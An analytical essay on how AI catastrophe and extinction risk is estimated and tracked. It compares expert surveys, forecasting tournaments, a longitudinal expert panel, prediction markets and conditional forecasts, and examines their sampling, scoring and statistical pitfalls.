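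Survey answers cluster at certain values, which makes small samples less reliable than the formula suggests. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If another 149 people were drawn from the same population, there is about a 23% chance that more than half would give such an answer, putting the median at 10% or higher. The median estimate of extinction risk would then have at least doubled without anyone changing their mind. With 1,321 people, the chance of this is between 1% and 2%.

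It would be better to report the share of respondents above several thresholds, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%, along with the mean. Those figures would show changes above and below the cluster of answers at 5%.

### The dispute over who responds

About 85% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 didn't take part. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI were more likely to respond, and that this inflated the risk estimates.

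In replies published by AI Impacts, Grace says the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and mentioned no risks. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a normal question answered it, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Even if all the missing people had been the least concerned, the medians would still have been 5%. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, but they can see only the first three pages, and extinction comes up only on the third.

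The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't responded. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, and authors with at least 1,000 citations 69%. But the groups' opinions about risk differed little, except that women expected less extreme outcomes of both kinds. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there gave a median extinction risk of 10%, so more responses from Asia would probably have raised the overall estimate.

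Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. At most, the subject had come up in conversation a few times. These respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to take a 15-minute survey because that danger alarms them.

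A moderate response bias could still have raised the median. On the impact question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome and 42.2% gave less. If the first group had been more than 1.37 times as likely to respond as the second (57.8 divided by 42.2), the true median would be below 5%. Some of the demographic gaps in response were bigger than that. But most invitees didn't know that the survey would ask about extinction, so their opinion of it probably didn't affect their response rate that strongly. Grace is probably right that committed worriers don't account for the result. The finding that many AI researchers see a real risk of catastrophe looks solid, though the exact figure of 5% is less certain.

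Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everybody else. This answers one objection to the survey, but it also weakens the survey as a measure of risk, because it suggests the median can't reflect much specialised knowledge. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave 9%, but that may be because worried people think about it more. Grace herself says there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable. She defends them mainly as evidence against the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

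A bias matters less for tracking risk if it stays the same from one survey to the next, but the bias in these surveys may change. The response rate has fallen with each published survey, and more invitees can guess the questions as the results become better known.

A larger survey has given a different impression. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that existential threat is not the main concern. Grace criticises the survey for its 4% response rate, for being unclear about how it chose whom to invite, and for excluding about 20% of completed responses.

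The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry most about something more likely. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario listed. Researchers' greatest worry is useful to know, but it isn't a probability, so asking about it repeatedly could not measure catastrophic risk.

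### Specialists and false trends

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was 20% for the chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity does too little technical safety research, and 30% for the chance that it will be drastically worse because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. In February 2026, a survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in the field, found a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for existential risk from AI among the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

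Between 2021 and 2026, the estimated risk either rose from 20% to 25% or fell from 30% to 25%, depending on which of the 2021 questions is used for comparison. The two surveys asked different questions of mostly different people, so their results are hard to compare. With 59 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would leave the median anywhere between about the 22nd and the 38th lowest answer. Neither survey was random, since the organisers chose whom to invite and the respondents chose whether to share their views.

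Differences in who is surveyed can easily outweigh any real change in opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an almost identical question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the median answer was 40–60% and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the researchers Grace surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap. Familiarity with the arguments also matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe.

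A change in who is surveyed can look like a trend in the estimates. The earliest baseline comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence. The experts' mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, defined as an existential catastrophe, was 18%. Grace's surveys, which sampled a different population, found means of 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, so the three figures together look like a steady decline over a decade.

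But the 18% depends heavily on who was in the sample. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth), and their estimates averaged 24%. Respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors averaged 8%. This second group is probably the closest match to Grace's published researchers, and on that comparison the estimate has hardly changed since 2012.

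The same error is possible with opinions about policy. In Grace's 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may well have shifted in three years, but the differences in question and sample could also produce that gap.

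A single survey series can also show a false trend if the mix of respondents changes. Suppose the mean estimate is always 16% among general AI researchers and 34% among safety specialists. If specialists make up 10% of respondents one year, the overall mean is 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 34%, or about 18%. If they make up 40% a few years later, the mean rises five points to about 23%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The mean can also fall this way when a survey expands from a small circle of specialists to the wider field.

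Survey teams can guard against this by reporting each group separately or by weighting the groups in the same proportions every time. In 2023, Grace's team analyzed the NeurIPS and ICML authors as a separate group. Both methods still leave hidden differences between one year's respondents and another's. A more direct remedy is to question the same people repeatedly, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does, and to track who drops out.

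## Forecasting tournaments, panels and markets

Forecasting projects require more work than surveys, which collect quick answers that nobody will grade. Participants spend hours on a question, write down their reasons and revise their answers as news comes in. They also get a score once the outcome is known, so over time they build up a track record.

The best-known record comes from a tournament on world politics that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, funded in the early 2010s. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. Its best methods of combining many people's answers beat the average of untrained forecasters working alone by 60%. The most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters. Their record is on short-range questions, which makes it weak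 evidence that they can judge the risk of extinction by 2100.

### Scoring a forecast without an outcome

Organisers can't score forecasts of human extinction by 2100 in the ordinary way, because nobody would be left to reward if extinction happened, and otherwise forecasters would have to wait until 2100 for the result. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and rewarding each person for how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. Organisers can then score the forecasts within days.

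A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question and answer honestly does best by doing the same, since careful work by both teams should lead to similar answers. But if everyone expects everyone else to enter zero without thinking, entering zero also wins the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that this second outcome disappears if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer and knows that at least one participant will always do that work.

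In their model, a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to the prize. The best answer is then

f = (αT + πM) / (α + π),

where T is the forecaster's own estimate and M is the average answer they expect from others. If they think the others are unbiased, T and M are the same and they report what they believe. Suppose instead that they put a risk at 10%, expect the others to say 2%, and give the prize three times as much weight as the truth. They will answer 4%.

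Karger and colleagues would prevent this by recruiting only people with strong forecasting records, whom nobody has reason to think biased. That seems reasonable for elections or oil prices, but many forecasters of AI risk think their colleagues are biased, and no record exists that could reassure them. People with private information also have a reason to withhold it, although large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

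Reciprocal scoring did well in an experiment with 1,284 online participants, who forecast COVID-19 figures, the weather, share prices and oil prices a few weeks ahead. One group was rewarded for matching the real outcomes, a second for matching the forecasts of a superforecaster panel (reciprocal scoring), and a control group received prizes at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group scored on real outcomes.

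However, the superforecasters on that panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so participants who predicted the panel were predicting people with a direct incentive to be right. Nobody on either team has that incentive when forecasting extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call reciprocal scoring a "silver-standard" measure that should be trusted only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias or helps predict real outcomes.

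### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, used the method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant fields. Over four stages, they forecast alone, then debated in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, and then debated in mixed teams. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

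For questions that end after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. Only the predictions about other people counted towards the reciprocal score. Participants could also win prizes for arguing well for their forecasts in writing.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give the median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

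| Risk from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

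Different expectations about timing explain only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. This assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table because only some participants answered.) The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement is about how dangerous such AI would be.

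In their written reasons, sceptics doubted that any AI system could manage the logistics of killing everyone, including millions of people in remote places. Others replied that there are many ways to do it and that an AI system would need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether safety was keeping pace with capabilities. Some expected the growing field of AI safety, with help from AI itself, to solve the problem, while others thought safety research was already falling behind.

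Few participants changed their minds during four months of debate, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this hard to explain if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing score. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

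Some participants offered more mundane explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They said the debate was in written threads among mostly anonymous teammates, replies could take more than a week, and many people's notes looked hasty. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

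The expert median comes from a small and unusual group. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question for 2100. Even if they had been a random sample, the median for all AI experts could plausibly lie anywhere between about the 9th and the 21st lowest of their answers.

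Forecasters with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they better predicted other people's answers, seemed to give lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median extinction risk of 0.088% by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, though that was just five people. Superforecasters as a group scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted experts about equally well. The institute grants that this may be because superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

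### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

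| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results all depend on the general pace of AI, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, and they are limited evidence that the experts are also nearer the truth about extinction. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air was 0.60 million tonnes a year by 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts expected more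 change from technology in general, which would explain why they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extends the current trend.

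Accuracy on these questions about 2024 had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk through 2100, so it can't be used to tell whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate. More results may not help much either, because the participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. The next questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, the experts gave a 9% chance, and the superforecasters 1%, that Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

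Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% rested partly on a judgement that very capable AI was far off, and they have since proved wrong about the speed of progress. The tournament doesn't show how much they would have changed their estimate in response.

### A panel that answers the same questions again

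The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to a risk tracker because it surveys the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025 and will run for three years, asking a new set of questions roughly every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. Most questions have outcomes that the organisers can check, and panelists explain their answers in writing.

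In spring 2026, the panel repeated a question for the first time. Panelists spread their probability over the levels that AI might reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10.

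The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers with those from nine months earlier, counting only people who took part both times. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. It hardly changed among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

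Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, which implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 levels. At least 204 of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times were experts, because the panel has only 60 superforecasters. The standard error of the experts' average change is therefore about 0.9/√204, or 0.06. Their average rose by 0.20, more than three times the standard error, so the rise is probably real. A survey that drew new people each time would have needed a much larger sample for the same precision.

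But the repeated question measures AI's impact, which could reach level 10 because AI cured most diseases or because it killed everyone. The answers therefore track roughly how powerful AI will become, not how dangerous AI of a given power would be. In the same round, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The panel has mostly asked about capabilities, adoption and economic effects, although it did forecast catastrophes in June 2026.

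The panelists still seem to underestimate progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. (One reader calculated that this meant solving five of just 15 problems.) If panelists keep raising their forecasts because progress keeps surprising them, part of the rise corrects earlier underestimates.

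### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's first report also contained a mistake that shows how easily a question's wording can distort a risk series. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The report presented this expected share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

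Readers objected in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose rapid progress if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The panel's scoring penalises the square of the error, so the panelist's best answer is the expected share, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If the scoring penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%. Under either rule, the answer differs from the 23% probability that readers wanted to know.

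The institute accepted the criticism and within weeks corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction can't settle how respondents interpreted the question. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question of how likely rapid progress is, and others probably did the same. The mix of interpretations could easily change between rounds, and that alone could produce a trend.

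The question was worded awkwardly so that the organisers could score the forecasts by counting votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Like reciprocal scoring, it asked about other people's opinions instead of an outcome that nobody could check, which made it harder to understand. One critic suggested also asking for the plain probability, which would take respondents a little more time and remove most of the ambiguity.

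### Public forecasts and betting markets

Public platforms update more often than any panel. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can enter a probability and change it at any time, and the site combines the answers. In 2018, the user Tamay started the site's main series on catastrophic risk, the *Ragnarök Question Series*. It defines a catastrophe as the loss of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and near-extinction as one that leads to the loss of at least 95% within 25 years.

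*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary by the same user, gives forecasts weighted by each forecaster's past accuracy. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 3.06% to 6.16%, and the estimated chance of near-extinction from AI rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. Estimates for engineered pathogens fell or stayed level over the same period, so forecasters had not become more pessimistic about every risk.

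In Metaculus's unweighted forecasts, by contrast, the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI fell from 35% to 25% as the number of forecasters grew from 368 to 468. The chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will kill at least 95% of people fell from 68% in Tamay's series to 30% on Metaculus as the number of forecasters on that question grew from 226 to 329.

AI's share of the risk of global catastrophe can fall even if forecasters don't think AI has become safer. Forecasters once put the chance of any global catastrophe by 2100 at 24% and AI's share at 35%. More recent figures are 35% and 25%. Multiplying each pair gives a chance of AI catastrophe of 8.4% earlier and 8.8% more recently, which is hardly a change. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different days and partly different people, but it shows why nobody should read AI's share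 as a risk estimate.

The forecasters are volunteers, and each question attracts a different group. About 1,700 of them put the chance of human extinction before 2100, from any cause, at 1% in jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). The 76 who answered lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024) put that chance at 2%. These forecasts are compatible only if a remnant of fewer than 5,000 people is quite likely to survive, which few of them can have had in mind. Forecasters can also disagree widely on a single question. When the forecast that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% or more of humanity stood at 45%, Metaculus showed a spread from 13% to 86%.

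On the play-money betting site Manifold, a market with 814 traders titled "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" stood at 14%. That is about 37 times the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by the same date.

Market prices normally carry information because traders profit by correcting them. Suppose a Yes share pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2100 and a No share pays $1 if it survives. However likely extinction is, the owner of a Yes share can never collect the $1, because they would be dead. They can profit only by selling the share first. This pushes traders towards No, so the price of Yes should be too low.

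Few traders have a reason to buy No either. At a Yes price of 14 cents, a No share costs 86 cents and pays $1 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year over 74 years. A trader who can earn 3% a year elsewhere should pay at most 11 cents for the No share, even if they are certain that humanity will survive. The Yes price could therefore rise to 89 cents before that trader had a reason to bet against it. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* concludes that these markets behave more like opinion polls. Metaculus doesn't tie up forecasters' money, but its users have joked that the best strategy is to enter the lowest possible number, because nobody would be left to deduct points if humanity died out.

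Traders can't collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct, and one Manifold user tried to get round this with the market *If humanity survives to 2100*. The creator promises to ask experts in 2100 what probability people in 2023 should have given to extinction or worse from AI before 2075, so every trader could in principle collect. But the experts would know that humanity had survived, which would probably make the danger look smaller than it was. The market stood at 38% with hardly any trading.

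## Forecasts made under stated conditions

A single probability of catastrophe covers every way AI might develop and every way companies and governments might respond. When it rises, readers can't tell whether forecasters expect more capable systems or weaker safeguards. Forecasters can separate the two by answering the same question several times under different conditions. If only the level of capability changes, the difference between their answers is roughly the extra risk they attribute to capability. If only the safeguards change, the difference is roughly how much they think the safeguards reduce the risk.

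### Slow and rapid progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same experts and superforecasters about once a month. In its wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In one, progress is slow up to 2030 and AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

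| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose a forecaster accepts the figures for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance. The overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the forecaster later raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the overall risk becomes 6%. Anyone following only the overall figure would see the risk rise by two-thirds, even though the forecaster's estimate for each speed of progress hasn't changed. The probabilities forecasters give to each speed may well be shifting, since the panel had raised its forecasts of AI's impact only weeks earlier.

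The example leaves out moderate progress, and blending medians this way can give the wrong result. For example, three forecasters might all give rapid progress a 50% chance. One puts the risk at 1% and another at 10%, both regardless of the speed of progress, while the third puts it at 2% for slow progress and 40% for rapid. Their median estimates are 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid, which blend to 6%. But their overall estimates are 1%, 10% and 21%, so the true median is 10%. An analyst can avoid this error by blending each person's answers first and then taking the median.

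The scenarios describe progress only up to 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's previous wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Many panelists who imagined slow progress to 2030 therefore probably still expected very powerful AI later in the century. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. So the gap between 2% and 10% seems to reflect lost time to prepare as well as the danger of the technology.

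The 2022 tournament used the same threshold, and its AI experts put the unconditional risk by 2100 at 12%, which is higher than any weighted average of 2% and 10%. The two groups of experts differ, and the 2022 group had unusually close ties to a movement that worries about AI, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried.

Panelists also estimated the chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts on this question, though in 2022 they were far less worried than experts about extinction. Some panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity, which may explain why people can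 expect serious accidents but doubt the worst outcomes.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 16% chance of one by then, so this forecast can be tested much sooner than any forecast about 2100.

A higher risk under rapid progress doesn't settle whether slower progress would be better overall, because slower progress could also reduce AI's benefits. In the panel's next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts forecast benefits under the same scenarios. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress.

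The panel did not forecast risk under different safeguards. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but the published forecasts don't show how much such a restriction would lower the risk of catastrophe.

### Adding safeguards

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 under different assumptions about AI capabilities and safeguards. The epidemic could be accidental or deliberate, but had to kill more than 100,000 people.

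The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies keep their most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

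By these medians, the new capability raises the risk by 0.95 percentage points and the safeguards lower it by 0.85, or about nine-tenths of the increase. A forecaster who was sure both would arrive would publish only the final 0.4%. Readers would see almost no change from 0.3% and might conclude that neither the capability nor the safeguards mattered.

The experts considered thirteen capabilities. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this to happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

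Taken literally, the experts' answers put the 2028 risk at now about five times the baseline. But in a later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a very similar outbreak in 2028, and the median forecast was again 0.3%. The study's definition also counted outbreaks that do $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate slightly.

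The two panels were different, so this is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. The newer panel may have worried less or counted on safeguards. But the original experts may also have misjudged what the test result would mean. Someone who expected AI to match top virologists in the 2030s, and had to imagine it happening by early 2026, might have pictured AI advancing rapidly in every part of biology. AI reached the milestone early without most of that broader progress.

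Parry and colleagues' panel also forecast the results of a real experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the models gave the novices no measurable help.

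Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also gave the estimates they would hold if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did. The median of those estimates was 0.7%. A repeat of the trial with newer models could show whether the forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would.

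### Twenty-four risks with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of dangers. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds. They considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years, and each expert rated only those within their own expertise.

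For each risk, the experts divided 100% probability among five levels of severity, once assuming no new AI-specific measures ("business as usual") and once assuming cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments ("pragmatic mitigations"). The top level, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The table gives the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome for four of the risks with the highest expected severity.

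| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. With mitigations, five still exceeded 10% and all 24 remained above 5%. The experts' estimates fell by 58% for competition between developers or states and by 39% for centralised power. The smaller reduction may mean the experts consider centralised power harder to prevent, but both business-as-usual estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for centralised power runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

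These percentages are far higher than the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's, partly because the threshold is much lower. But the Delphi experts also seem more pessimistic. The panel's experts implied a chance of about 16% that AI will cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though their definition required a million deaths if the harm was physical. The comparison is inexact because that definition also included harm to democracy and privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such studies may be unusually concerned, and that specialists may overrate the risks they study.

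Adding up the 24 figures would not give the overall chance of a catastrophe either, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for it. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the same few disasters accounted for all of the risks, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure in the table.

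The mitigation scenario is also vague. Saeri and colleagues described it in one sentence because they worried that a more specific version, such as spending a given share of GDP, would anchor the answers. Experts may therefore have imagined different policies. The study can't show which safeguards would work, and the experts did not estimate how likely governments and companies are to adopt any.

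If the team repeated the study in 2028, "business as usual" would include any safeguards that governments and companies had adopted since 2025, so the experts would also need to estimate the risk without those safeguards.

### Looking for early indicators

Conditional forecasts can also help identify which near-term events would reveal most about a distant risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in an "adversarial collaboration", a joint project between people who disagree. It included 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Participants forecast the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years.

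The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they were responding to outside events, as policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

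The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards. The median sceptic thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant said 2045.

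Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of catastrophe. The institute ranked these by the expected change in belief, which depends on how much an answer would change someone's estimate and how likely that answer is. Whether robots will rise up next year is a poor crux because, although an uprising would change everyone's estimate, it almost certainly won't happen.

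One of the institute's examples is a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux event a 20% chance of happening. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. The average of these, weighted by probability, is still 25%. To measure how informative the crux is, one can average the squared changes:

0.2 × (0.188)² + 0.8 × (0.047)² ≈ 0.0088.

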